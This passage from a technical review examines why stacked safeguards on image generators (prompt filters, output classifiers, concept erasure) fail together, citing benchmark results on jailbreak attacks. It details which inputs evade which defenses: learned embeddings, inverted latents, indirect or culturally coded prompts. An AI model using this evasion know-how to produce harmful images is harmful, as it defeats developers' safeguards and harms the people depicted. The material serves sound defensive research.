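Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of web images with English captions, while OpenAI trained CLIP on its own collection. The original generator and checker therefore had different training sets, though both sets came from the internet. The overlap would be greater if the checker used one of the CLIP models that LAION publishes, such as CLIP-ViT-g-14-laion2B, which is named after the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion.

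Layers trained on the same data can share a blind spot when the data include pictures of something harmful but the captions rarely name it. A hate symbol known mainly in one region might appear in the background of many photographs of rallies. A generator could learn to draw the symbol as part of a rally, while a classifier trained on the same captions would not learn what it means. According to the CompVis card, the data probably underrepresent communities that use languages other than English. However, if the data also lack pictures of the symbol, the generator may not be able to draw it.

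If a developer uses the same classifier to clean the training data and to check the generator's output, both layers could miss the same kinds of harmful pictures. The pictures that the classifier misses stay in the training set, the generator learns to produce similar ones, and the classifier is likely to miss those too. The output check would then rarely trigger, and the developer might conclude that the cleaning had worked. Black Forest Labs removed several categories of explicit material before training FLUX.2, but it does not identify the classifiers it used, so it is unclear whether FLUX.2 has this problem.

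People could check for it by labelling a sample of the cleaned training data by hand and comparing the harmful pictures that remain with those that get past the output classifier. For gaps in the captions, the simplest test is to add labelled examples of the missing category to one layer's training set. If that layer then catches pictures that both layers used to miss, the data were at least part of the cause.

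### The same definition of harm

Two layers with different encoders and training data can still enforce the same incomplete policy. Giving Stable Diffusion a second, much better classifier for the same 17 sexual concepts would not have blocked gore. Anything a shared policy omits counts towards γ, the lower bound on the joint miss rate.

Different companies' policies can have similar gaps. *Distilling Adversarial Prompts from Safety Benchmarks* (2023) compared prompts from the I2P benchmark with a list of 800 words that the image service Midjourney reportedly banned. The list would have blocked 34% of the prompts, but it would have blocked sexual prompts at almost four times the rate of prompts for some other kinds of harm. Stable Diffusion's checker focused even more heavily on sexual content. Both companies may have independently worried most about sexual images.

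A benchmark cannot reveal a gap that it shares with the layers it tests. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel the I2P prompts, 35% turned out to involve copyright infringement, a category missing from the original labels. Under those labels, a pipeline that let through every copyrighted character would have had no copyright misses. To find policy gaps, testers therefore have to judge the images by a broader definition of harm than the layers enforce.

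Once testers have found a gap, they can check its cause by changing only the policy. This is easy with language models that accept a written policy at the moment of use, such as the Mistral classifier in the table, which the model-hosting company FriendliAI offers. The developer phrases its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence. If adding the missing category to both layers' policies removes the joint misses, the definition was the cause. If the misses remain, the models probably cannot recognise the material.

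Two layers that use the same model could behave quite differently if their instructions differ. When Jin and colleagues added a few worked examples to GPT-4o's instructions for checking prompts, the share of harmless prompts it flagged fell from 55% to 29%, while the share of harmful prompts it caught fell only from 91% to 87%.

Layers can also share a strictness setting. According to Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?*, the FLUX API moderates both prompts and uploaded images, and one number from 0 to 5 controls how sensitive the moderation is. A customer who raises the number to stop false refusals of prompts may also loosen the check on uploaded images.

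### The same vendor or model

Buying several layers from one vendor can combine all of these overlaps, because a company may reuse its encoders, labelled data and policy across products. A developer can end up relying on one vendor by choosing the best performer for each layer. In the tests by Jin and colleagues, GPT-4o caught the largest share of harmful material both as a prompt filter and as an output classifier, so a developer who considered only that score would use it for both. If GPT-4o has not learned what an obscure symbol means, it may miss both the symbol's name in the prompt and the symbol itself in the picture.

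A vendor may also prefer the same balance between misses and false refusals in all its products. Microsoft's Azure moderation services for text and images both rarely flag harmless material but miss most harmful material. The text service caught 32% of harmful prompts and flagged 0.2% of harmless ones. However, Jin and colleagues tested the two services on separate datasets, so their results can't show whether the services miss the same requests.

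Some developers combine filters from several vendors. NVIDIA's page for FLUX.1 Kontext, an earlier model from Black Forest Labs, describes filters from the company Hive for child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate imagery, alongside adjustable filters for other categories such as gore. For the hosted version of FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs uses its own filters along with filters from Hive and Microsoft. Using several vendors makes it less likely that one company's mistake affects every check, but filters from different suppliers may still share components. For example, CompVis published the Stable Diffusion checker and other researchers built Q16, but both depend on CLIP.

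The direct test for a problem shared by two layers is to replace one with another vendor's product, give it the same policy if possible, and set it to the same false refusal rate. If the joint miss rate falls by more than the new layer's own miss rate would explain, the original layers shared a problem. If every vendor's product misses the same images, those images are probably hard to classify.

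### When different encoders leave a gap

A prompt filter that shares no components with the generator can be worse than one that does. Li, Wang and Wang (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that when the two interpret text through different encoders, the filter can miss a meaning that the generator recovers. The filter may then let through a prompt that the generator can turn into a harmful image.

Mage-Flow's design reduces this mismatch because the filter and the generator both start from Qwen's interpretation of the prompt. Some mismatch remains because the filter outputs a verdict, while the generator uses Qwen's internal activations directly, and these can contain details that do not affect the verdict.

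Replacing a shared encoder to remove a common cause of failure could open such a gap and raise the joint miss rate. To check for this risk, the developer would generate images from both the harmful prompts that the filter flags and those it misses, as in a measurement of φ, and compare the two sets. If the missed prompts produce harmful images less often than the flagged ones, the filter and the generator are offsetting each other's failures. Otherwise, the generator is not making up for the filter's misses.

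### From a shared part to a failure rate

Two layers that share a part could fail together for that reason, but the shared part does not show how often they do. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, Q16 missed 59% of the harmful images, and the Multihead Detector missed 46% of the same images. If their misses were independent, both would miss 27% of the images. From the two miss rates alone, the joint rate could be as low as 5%, if their misses overlap as little as possible, or as high as 46%, if Q16 misses everything that the Multihead Detector misses. Both use CLIP, which is a reason to expect a figure above 27% but does not narrow the range. Finding the actual rate would require both classifiers' decisions on each image.

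## Experiments on concept erasure and the text encoder

A prompt filter and concept erasure can fail together without sharing a component if both respond to the words of the request. Suppose a developer erases gore by breaking the connection between words such as "blood" and the pictures they normally produce. A description of a stabbing victim that avoids the usual words might get past the filter and bring back the gore. If the developer instead removes the generator's ability to draw wounds, the same description would still get past the filter, but the picture would contain no gore. Some erasure methods do the first, some do the second, and some do a bit of both.

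### Training the denoiser away from a concept

Many later studies use Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) as a point of comparison. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. The method needs only a short description of the concept, such as "nudity", and no pictures. Training starts with two copies of the denoising network. One copy stays frozen, and the program adjusts the other until its predictions match this target:

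ε(xₜ, c, t) ← ε₀(xₜ, t) − η · [ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]

Here xₜ is the partly denoised image at step t, and c is the description of the concept. The frozen network predicts the noise ε₀, and the adjusted network predicts ε. A term written without c is a prediction made without a prompt. η sets the strength of the erasure.

The part in square brackets is the difference that the description makes to the prediction, so it points towards the concept. An ordinary generator adds a multiple of this difference at every step, which is how a prompt influences the picture. ESD trains the network to subtract it instead. After 1,000 small updates, the description pushes the picture away from the concept.

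The layers a developer trains determine whether erasure depends on the prompt's wording. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention, where the prompt enters the network. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other styles. ESD-u changes the other layers, which contribute to a picture whether or not the prompt mentions the concept. Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for nudity and tested it on the 4,703 prompts of the I2P benchmark. Images with exposed body parts fell from 796 to 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had removed explicit pictures from the training data, produced 417. Many of the prompts contain no explicit terms, so ESD-u suppressed much nudity that a word list would have missed.

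Like ESD-x, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes the cross-attention layers, where the text influences the image. It calculates the new weights directly from a formula instead of training them gradually.

### Editing or retraining the text encoder

A developer can also leave the denoiser unchanged and modify the embeddings it receives. SafeText, one of the methods in the survey by Xie and colleagues, retrains the text encoder to preserve the embeddings of harmless prompts and move those of harmful prompts far from their original values.

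Ahn and Jung (2025) give the harmful prompts a more specific destination in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*. For each harmful prompt in the training set, their method, DES, finds the harmless prompt with the least similar embedding. It then calculates a target

d = s − k · n / ‖n‖

where s is the embedding of the harmless prompt, n is the embedding of "nudity", ‖n‖ is its length, and k sets how far to move away from it. Training turns the harmful prompt's embedding towards d, holds the harmless embeddings in place, and makes the embedding of "nudity" match that of an empty prompt. The whole process takes about 90 seconds.

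This protection changes only the text encoder, so the denoiser can still draw everything it could before, and restoring the original encoder brings back the old behaviour. But an encoder groups prompts by meaning as well as by exact words, so an edited one can handle unusual wording that a word list would miss, provided it places that wording near the concept. Ahn and Jung found that prompts designed to evade safeguards had embeddings similar to that of "nudity" before training, and that training moved them away along with plainly worded prompts.

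### Steering during sampling

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) leaves all the weights unchanged. At each denoising step, the network makes one extra prediction for a text that describes unsafe content, and the program steers the picture away from it. Leaving out some details of how the method scales the correction, the combined prediction is

ε₀(xₜ, t) + α · [ε₀(xₜ, c, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)] − β · [ε₀(xₜ, u, t) − ε₀(xₜ, t)]

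where c is now the user's prompt, u is the description of unsafe content, and α and β are strengths. The first bracket pulls the picture towards the request, and the second pushes it away from the unsafe content. ESD trains a similar subtraction into the weights, while Safe Latent Diffusion repeats it for every image.

The correction uses the half-finished picture and a fixed description, u, so it does not require a forbidden word in the prompt. This matters because Stable Diffusion sometimes produces inappropriate images from prompts that mention nothing inappropriate. The method can still suppress only content that the network connects with u.

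Some newer steering methods depend much more on the prompt. The method in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares the prompt's embedding with stored examples of the concept and applies the correction only if one of them is similar enough. This effectively puts a small prompt filter inside the eraser, so a prompt that falls below the similarity threshold gets no protection from the eraser.

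### Whether the concept is still there

A model that no longer draws a church when the prompt contains "church" might be unable to draw one, or it might only have lost the connection between the word and the object. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these cases in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three art styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. For every method, a classifier recognised the erased concept in less than 5% of images generated from ordinary prompts.

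Further tests gave the testers more access. In one, the testers had the full edited model and supplied a learned embedding, a list of numbers that takes the place of a word. In another, the original model carried out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. The table shows how often the erased concept returned and how often the classifier could still recognise unrelated concepts.

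| Method | Returned with learned embedding | Returned after 10 steps by the original model | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71% | 62% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 66% | 55% | 71% |
| RECE | 58% | 45% | 72% |
| ESD-u | 32% | 37% | 70% |
| STEREO | 6% | 21% | 53% |
| Task vector | 6% | 6% | 60% |
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 3% | 52% |

RECE is a version of UCE that repeatedly looks for embeddings that bring the concept back and removes them. The task-vector method trains the network to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent trains the network directly to make the concept less likely. STEREO is a later method that trains against attacks.

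Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both versions of ESD mainly steer the model around a concept, while gradient ascent comes closest to removing it. The pictures generated in place of the concept support this conclusion. As the researchers increased the strength of erasure, gradient ascent and the task vector tended to produce one consistent substitute. ESD produced more varied pictures, which would be expected if the word no longer guided the generator towards anything in particular.

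The return of a concept doesn't prove that the edited model had retained it. People use learned embeddings to teach generators new objects, so the embedding might supply some of what the model had lost. But it can't have supplied everything, because then erasure by gradient ascent would have failed too. Gradient ascent also damages unrelated concepts, so some of its resistance to recovery may come from weakening the model in general.

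Text alone was less effective at recovering the concepts. For UCE, adversarial prompts, which testers design to defeat a safeguard, brought back 27%, compared with 71% for learned embeddings. Users of a hosted product can usually enter only text, so the figures for full access overstate what most of them could do.

### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) is a larger comparison of input types. It tested ESD, UCE and Receler on Stable Diffusion 1.4 by erasing ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. *Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) is a small add-on trained against adversarial prompts. Each category had 150 ordinary prompts, and an object detector checked each image for the erased object.

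The testers used learned embeddings and inverted latents. An inverted latent is a starting point made from an existing picture that replaces the usual random noise, as in some photo-editing tools. For each of these inputs, the testers had access to either the edited model or only the unedited version.

| Input | Model available to testers | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 26% | 18% | 15% |
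| Adversarial prompt | – | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Learned embedding | Unedited | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Learned embedding | Edited | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Unedited | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Inverted latent, empty prompt | Edited | 93% | 95% | 94% |

The unedited generator drew the requested object for 96% of ordinary prompts, so all three methods worked fairly well in normal use. With full access, either kind of input brought the erased objects back in more than 90% of images for ESD and UCE. Receler did better against learned embeddings, but not against inverted latents.

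The results for inverted latents are weaker evidence about what remains in the generator. Weng and colleagues point out that an inverted latent already contains information about the picture. A denoiser might therefore be able to rebuild an airplane from it without having learned what airplanes look like. A useful comparison would be a model whose training data contained no airplanes.

One result does suggest that the object's name triggers the erasure. With full access and an inverted latent, the object returned more than 92% of the time when the prompt was empty, but less often, though still more than half the time, when the prompt named it.

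Weng and colleagues also built IRECE, a repair that looks for the erased object in the half-finished picture and replaces that region with noise. In the test with an inverted latent, an empty prompt and the edited model, it cut the return rate from 93% to 35% for ESD, from 95% to 54% for UCE, and from 94% to 42% for Receler. IRECE can intervene even when the user's prompt is empty because it acts on a region of the picture.

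### Adversarially trained erasers

Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) designed *STEREO* to defend against attacks that use learned embeddings. Earlier erasers with adversarial training defended mostly against text prompts. In its first stage, STEREO repeatedly erases the concept, searches for inputs that bring it back, and saves those inputs. In the second stage, it returns to the original model and trains it once to avoid all the saved inputs. A harmless "anchor" concept in the training target helps preserve the model's ability to draw other things.

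*BARRIER* (2026) compares several erasers on nudity, using STEREO's test set-up. AdvUnlearn, an adversarially trained text encoder, did as well as STEREO against two kinds of adversarial text prompt, with nudity returning in under 5% of attempts for both erasers. But with learned embeddings, nudity returned in 66% of attempts with AdvUnlearn and 4% with STEREO, compared with 95% on the unedited model.

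The same kind of attack can give very different results in another laboratory. Ahn and Jung report that it succeeded only 6% of the time against both AdvUnlearn and their own method, but it also succeeded only 35% of the time against the unedited model. The attack might succeed more often against their method in the stronger version of the test, in which almost every attempt on the unedited model worked.

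Later tests support most of what Srivatsan and colleagues claimed about robustness. *SuMa* (2025) confirms that STEREO resists an embedding attack that defeats AdvUnlearn, though with a loss of image quality. Lu and colleagues found that erased objects and styles returned in only 6% of images generated with learned embeddings. They also found that the STEREO model finished the erased concept 3% of the time when the original model carried out the first five denoising steps, and 21% of the time when it carried out the first ten. The STEREO model had apparently kept some ability to complete the concept once enough of it was visible.

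Erasers can improve on ESD and UCE without adversarial training. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) tested erasers that switch off particular neurons or internal features, and found them considerably more robust on nudity. The most robust, ConceptPrune, sets the neurons associated with the concept to zero. BARRIER itself uses no adversarial training and limited the return of nudity to 14% against learned embeddings, but one kind of adversarial text prompt still succeeded 38% of the time.

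### The cost to other pictures

Stronger erasure tends to damage pictures that break no rule. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by increasing η in ESD-u. At η = 1, the method removed 83% of nudity and reduced a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, it removed 92% of nudity but reduced accuracy by 34%. The damage also depends on the concept. Erasing the French horn reduced the classifier's accuracy on nine other objects from 76% to 49%. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same subtraction to generators that produce an image piece by piece, where a higher strength also generally erases more but lowers image quality.

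Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some of this damage is unavoidable. Pictures of related things, such as horses and donkeys, produce overlapping patterns of activity inside the generator. Their result gives a lower bound on the disturbance to other concepts:

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L

In this formula, γ limits how far the edit moves the activity for other concepts on average, and κ is the share of the erased concept's region that other concepts also occupy. ε is the highest chance, over all prompts, that the erased concept still appears, and L describes how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activity changes. The bound allows perfect erasure without disturbing other concepts only when κ is zero. The proof assumes that any robust edit moves all of the concept's activity by at least some minimum amount.

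To test the prediction, Wang and colleagues ran 13 erasers on four animals and on castles. STEREO removed the target from 99.8% of images with direct prompts, but kept 18% of the original model's performance on closely related concepts and 71% on unrelated ones. Its performance on related concepts was worst where the estimated overlap (κ) was greatest, with 32% kept after it erased castles (κ = 0.27) and 2% after it erased dogs (κ = 0.89). UCE kept 89% of the performance on related concepts but removed the target less reliably. No method removed the target from more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of the performance on related concepts.

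General measures of image quality can miss this kind of damage. In *BARRIER*'s comparison, erasing nudity with STEREO raised the model's FID score, for which lower is better, only from 14.1 to 15.7. FID averages over many kinds of picture, so it may change little even if the model can no longer draw puppies. For nudity, the closely related concept is the human body. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) reports that, under attack, models treated with many of the erasure methods either produce nudity again or fail to draw a person at all.

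DES reduced the model's measured performance less. Its FID score was slightly better than the unedited model's (15.4 compared with 16.6), though its pictures matched their prompts slightly less closely. These are again averages over general prompts. Wang and colleagues did not test harmful concepts, so it is unclear how much their bound matters for gore, where the related pictures might include surgery and stage make-up.

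### Unusual wording as a common cause

*TRCE*, a paper on a two-stage eraser, notes that existing methods have trouble with harmful concepts that a prompt only implies, for example through metaphor. Prompt filters can miss such prompts for the same reason. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) argues that text-based steering remains tied to the prompts a developer used during erasure, and proposes using reference pictures as well.

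UCE and ESD-x mainly cut the concept's link to text, so they seem most likely to share this weakness with a filter. Retrained text encoders belong with them because they leave the denoiser unchanged, although they can cover a wide range of wording. Gradient ascent, task vectors and STEREO come closer to removing the visual concept, so their failures should depend less on how the prompt is phrased. ESD-u lies between these two groups. Safe Latent Diffusion is harder to place because it acts on the image as it forms but relies on the network's response to a text description.

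Wang and colleagues' tests allow a rough comparison of how well erasers work on direct and indirect prompts. The direct prompts named the target, and the indirect ones left it unnamed but described a scene where it usually appears. The unedited generator drew the target in 59% of images from the indirect prompts. Dividing each eraser's rate on those prompts by 59% gives the share of the leakage that remained, and the same can be done for the direct prompts.

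| Method | Target remaining, direct prompts | Target remaining, indirect prompts |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19% | 18% |
| SEOT | 17% | 42% |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.5% | 15% |
| STEREO | 0.2% | 6% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.4% | 0.9% |

SEOT, which alters the prompt's embedding during generation, was much less effective when the prompt did not name the target. AdvUnlearn showed the same pattern at lower rates. Both results would be expected if unusual wording were a common cause. But UCE, which had seemed the clearest case of a cut link, did about equally well on both kinds of prompt. Its results varied widely between concepts, so the average may not mean much, but it is still a reason not to assume that every eraser of this type fails on the prompts that a filter misses.

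Safe Latent Diffusion did best in this test, but Ahn and Jung found that a strong setting of it still produced nudity for 62% of adversarial prompts, compared with 78% for the unedited model. The two tests used different concepts, settings and prompts. A method that handles indirect descriptions of horses may be much less reliable against prompts designed to produce nudity.

If a product accepts learned embeddings or inverted latents, a filter that checks only text may have nothing to flag, and the same inputs often get past ESD and UCE. Both layers then fail because the harmful content did not arrive as text. Removing the visual concept from the model would help against learned embeddings, and checking uploaded pictures could stop some harmful material before it reaches the generator.

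### Prompt filters and erasers on the same prompts

None of these erasure studies reports how often a prompt filter and an eraser fail on the same request. Ahn and Jung come closest. They ran several filters and erasers on four published sets of adversarial prompts for nudity, but tested each safeguard on its own. They counted the prompts that each filter failed to flag and, for each eraser, the images in which a detector found nudity.

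The separate results limit what the joint miss rate could be. The table combines the figures for Microsoft's text filter and ESD. The last two columns are calculated from these results, and in every set the smallest possible joint rate is zero.

| Prompt set | Filter missed | ESD produced nudity | Both, if independent within the set | Both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 18% | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
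| MMA-Diffusion | 26% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 8.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 44% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| P4D | 72% | 26% | 19% | 26% |
| Average | 40% | 15% | 8.2% | 15% |

Multiplying the two overall averages gives 6.2%. The fourth column averages 8.2% because the sets that were harder for the filter also tended to be harder for ESD. Difficulty is therefore a common cause here too. Four sets are too few to tell how general this is, and researchers designed the prompts in all four to get past safeguards.

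A sufficiently good eraser makes the correlation less important. DES produced nudity for an average of 0.5% of the same prompts, so DES combined with any filter would let through at most 0.5%, however much their failures overlapped. That limit applies only to these fixed prompts. When the testers had full access to the edited model, their most successful attack on DES in text-to-image generation worked 18% of the time.

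## Benchmarks that run fixed prompts through prompt and image filters

The erasure studies tested each safeguard separately. Some benchmarks instead send one list of prompts through a whole pipeline and measure how much gets past both the prompt filter and the output classifier.

### How people labelled the prompts and images

Counting a filter's misses requires accurate labels, because a filter that passes a harmless prompt has made no mistake. For JailbreakDiffBench, Jin and colleagues collected 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts from seven sources, including the I2P benchmark, the forum 4chan, and DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts from real users of Stable Diffusion. Five people labelled each prompt separately, kept any label that at least three of them had chosen, and discussed the prompts that had no majority. By their labels, 37% of the prompts were safe or unrelated to image safety.

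Copyright infringement accounted for about a third of the harmful prompts, and Jin and colleagues used only some of these. They ended up with 3,750 harmful prompts in nine categories. To test output classifiers, they used ten models to generate 10,000 images from 1,000 of the prompts, had people label the images, and kept 5,439 harmful ones.

### Categories that many prompt filters miss

The overall catch rates of the prompt filters combine these 3,750 ordinary harmful prompts with 2,000 from an attack dataset, MMA-Diffusion. The attack prompts were easier to catch. Weighted by the number of prompts in each category, the catch rates on ordinary and attack prompts were 30% and 70% for OpenAI's moderation service, 79% and 93% for GPT-4o-mini, and 77% and 96% for NSFW-Text-Classifier, the best of the trained classifiers.

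The 30% for OpenAI's service matches Kim and colleagues' result on standard English prompts from another benchmark. In their test, an open-source classifier with the same name as the one above caught 72%.

The table shows the share of ordinary prompts that each filter caught in six of the nine categories, and the share of harmless prompts it flagged.

| Prompt filter | Harmless flagged | Sexual | Violence | Illegal activity | Disinformation | Copyright | Shocking |
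|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 1.6% | 31% | 21% | 8% | 6% | 12% | 18% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 15% | 87% | 86% | 65% | 76% | 45% | 64% |
| Google moderation | 10% | 71% | 88% | 93% | 64% | 30% | 55% |
| Azure moderation | 0.2% | 46% | 30% | 5% | 3% | 1% | 5% |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.1% | 70% | 50% | 12% | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
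| GPT-4o | 55% | 93% | 93% | 97% | 94% | 88% | 74% |

Of the nine categories, NSFW-Text-Classifier, Google, Azure and GPT-4o-mini performed worst on copyright. GPT-4o performed worst on shocking content, which includes gore like the picture of the stabbing victim. No filter in the table caught more than 74% of shocking content.

Two filters will miss the same prompts more often than chance if they are weak on the same categories. NSFW-Text-Classifier missed 23% of the ordinary harmful prompts, and Google's service missed 26%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 6.1% of the prompts. If their misses were independent only within each category, the predicted rate would be 8.1%, which corresponds to a correlation (φ) of about 0.11. Copyright and shocking content make up 24% of the prompts but 71% of these predicted joint misses. The true correlation is probably higher, because some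 prompts within a category are harder than others.

Some of these gaps may come from policy, since a company might not intend its moderation service to detect copyright infringement. Policy can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because Jin and colleagues listed copyright in its instructions and it still missed 44% of copyright prompts. But they left copyright out of GPT-4o's instructions for checking images, although the human labellers counted it as harmful. A developer who copied both sets of instructions would have an output classifier that was not instructed to check for the category GPT-4o-mini is worst at detecting.

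Most output classifiers caught less than the better prompt filters did. GPT-4o did best, followed by a fine-tuned version of the Multihead Detector, which caught 55% of the harmful images and flagged 5.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service, which also accepts images, caught 4% and wrongly flagged 0.3%. Jin and colleagues did not break these results down by category, so it is unclear whether the output classifiers are weak in the same categories as the prompt filters.

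### Many bypasses, few harmful images

Jin and colleagues ran their pipeline test on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and six other open generators, with GPT-4o-mini checking the prompts and the Multihead Detector checking the images. They started with 400 prompts, including 50 from each category except copyright, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the images were harmful. The table gives the lowest and highest result across the seven generators for each of the five attack methods.

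| Attack method | Bypass rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 54–58.5% | 4.75–8.25% |
| PGJ | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6% |
| SneakyPrompt | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.5–0.75% | 0.5–0.75% |

The gap between the two rates on Stable Diffusion 1.5 also appears on the other generators. On average, 56% of DACA's attempts passed both filters, but only 6.4% of all attempts produced a harmful image. Nearly nine in ten of the images that passed the filters were therefore harmless according to the judge.

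An output classifier is right to pass a harmless image, so a bypass is a joint miss only if the image is harmful. A set of prompts so vague that the generator drew only landscapes would have a bypass rate close to 100%. Because of the trade-off between evasion and fidelity, a high bypass rate can reflect either weak filters or prompts that have lost their harmful content.

DACA's bypass rate shows that rewording weakened the prompt filter. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57% of DACA's prompts passed both filters, so at least 57% passed GPT-4o-mini. In the separate test of prompt filters, GPT-4o-mini missed only about 17% of ordinary prompts in the same eight categories. Much of the protection in the full pipeline therefore came from the generator, which often failed to draw the harmful content.

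People checked the images that the judge had called harmful and agreed in nearly every case, so DACA's success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 8.25% to 8%. But under Jin and colleagues' definition, this check can lower the rate but not raise it, because it leaves out harmful images that the judge missed. GPT-4o missed 14% of harmful images when they tested it as an output classifier, so the true rates may be somewhat higher. Unreliable automatic judges are also a problem in other attack studies.

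Oddly, the two rates are identical on all seven generators for SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, which would mean that every image that passed the filters was harmful. Jin and colleagues may have recorded unsuccessful attempts differently for these methods, in which case their bypass rates are not comparable with those of DACA and PGJ. They also don't report separate pass rates for the two filters, so φ can't be calculated from this test.

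### Harm that depends on the culture

*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) reports pass rates for each filter and for the pair. It studies pictures that are harmful in one culture but look ordinary elsewhere. In parts of East Asia, for example, a picture of a man in a green hat is a joke about his wife being unfaithful. A prompt filter and an output classifier that both lack this knowledge would pass the same request for the same reason.

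The benchmark is based on 1,452 symbols, gestures, phrases and practices from six world regions. Each one had to look unremarkable to outsiders but have a harmful meaning documented in at least two independent sources, such as the Anti-Defamation League's database of hate symbols or Indian court cases on caste insults. A language model drafted the candidates, and two student researchers for each region, at least one of them a native speaker, checked every one. Agreement between the two researchers was fairly high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

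A language model then wrote everyday scenes around these elements and checked its own drafts. Native speakers from the region reviewed every prompt the researchers had kept, and removed those they did not find harmful. This produced 10,709 culture-specific prompts. Another 2,648 control prompts describe harm that anyone can recognise, such as an armed robbery.

Jang and colleagues also tested whether recognising the harm takes cultural knowledge. They had a language model score each prompt from 0 to 10, with and without a description of the relevant region's history and customs. The description raised the average score of the culture-specific prompts from 6.92 to 7.74 but left the controls almost unchanged (6.65 and 6.63). The gain depended on having the right description. When the model received the European description for East Asian prompts, their average score fell from 7.67 to 7.16,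 which was lower than with no description.

Even without a regional description, though, the model scored the culture-specific prompts slightly higher than the openly harmful controls. It had an advantage over a real filter because its instructions named the type of harm to look for, but the scores still suggest that many of these scenes look less innocent to outsiders than intended.

The researchers then ran a subset of the prompts through five image pipelines. All five used the same prompt filter, which passed 92.1% of the controls and 98.9% of the culture-specific prompts. The table shows the other results.

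| Generator | Controls past image filter | Controls past both | Culture-specific past image filter | Culture-specific past both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 96.4% | 90.0% | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 97.1% | 90.7% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 92.1% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 91.4% | 83.6% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
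| FLUX.1-dev | 95.0% | 89.3% | 97.2% | 96.1% |

On average, 96.3% of the culture-specific prompts passed both filters. Jang and colleagues contrast this with rates of 0.6% to 55.2% for published attacks. The ends of that range match the average bypass rates of Ring-A-Bell and DACA on the same five generators in Jin and colleagues' test. DACA's average attack success rate on those generators was only 6.25%, so this comparison of bypass rates is a poor guide to how many harmful images each set of prompts would produce.

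The controls also passed both filters 88% of the time, so these filters were weak against openly harmful prompts as well. Llama Guard 4, a moderation model from Meta, did much better as a text filter, blocking 54% of the full set of culture-specific prompts and 51% of the controls. In the same larger test, Stable Diffusion's safety checker passed 99.2% of the culture-specific images. However much these two filters overlap in what they block, about 45% of the culture-specific prompts would get past both. The test had no harmless prompts, so it did not measure how many legitimate requests Llama Guard would refuse.

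Llama Guard was weakest on religious harm, where it blocked 37% of the culture-specific prompts. Missing cultural knowledge is a plausible reason for different filters to miss the same prompts in this category, but how many they all miss depends on which filters a developer combines.

### Calculating φ from the control prompts

If the two filters on Stable Diffusion 1.5 were independent, 88.8% of the controls (92.1% × 96.4%) would pass both. In fact, 90.0% did, so the filters blocked the same controls more often than independent filters would. The correlation (φ), calculated from these rounded percentages, is about 0.24.

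Jang and colleagues do not state how many prompts they used in this test. The smallest number of controls that reproduces all the percentages is 140. With that number, the percentages become the following counts:

| Generator | Caught by text filter | Caught by image filter | Caught by both | Expected if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.23 |
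| Stable Diffusion XL 0.9 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 11 | 11 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.09 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

The table counts catches, but φ would be the same for misses, because two filters that catch the same prompts also miss the same prompts. The correlation is positive for four generators and slightly negative for the fifth.

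On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the image filter caught 4 of the 11 control prompts that the text filter had flagged, but only 7 of the 129 it had passed. These counts give little support to Jang and colleagues' suggestion that a control prompt that gets past one filter probably still contains something the other will catch.

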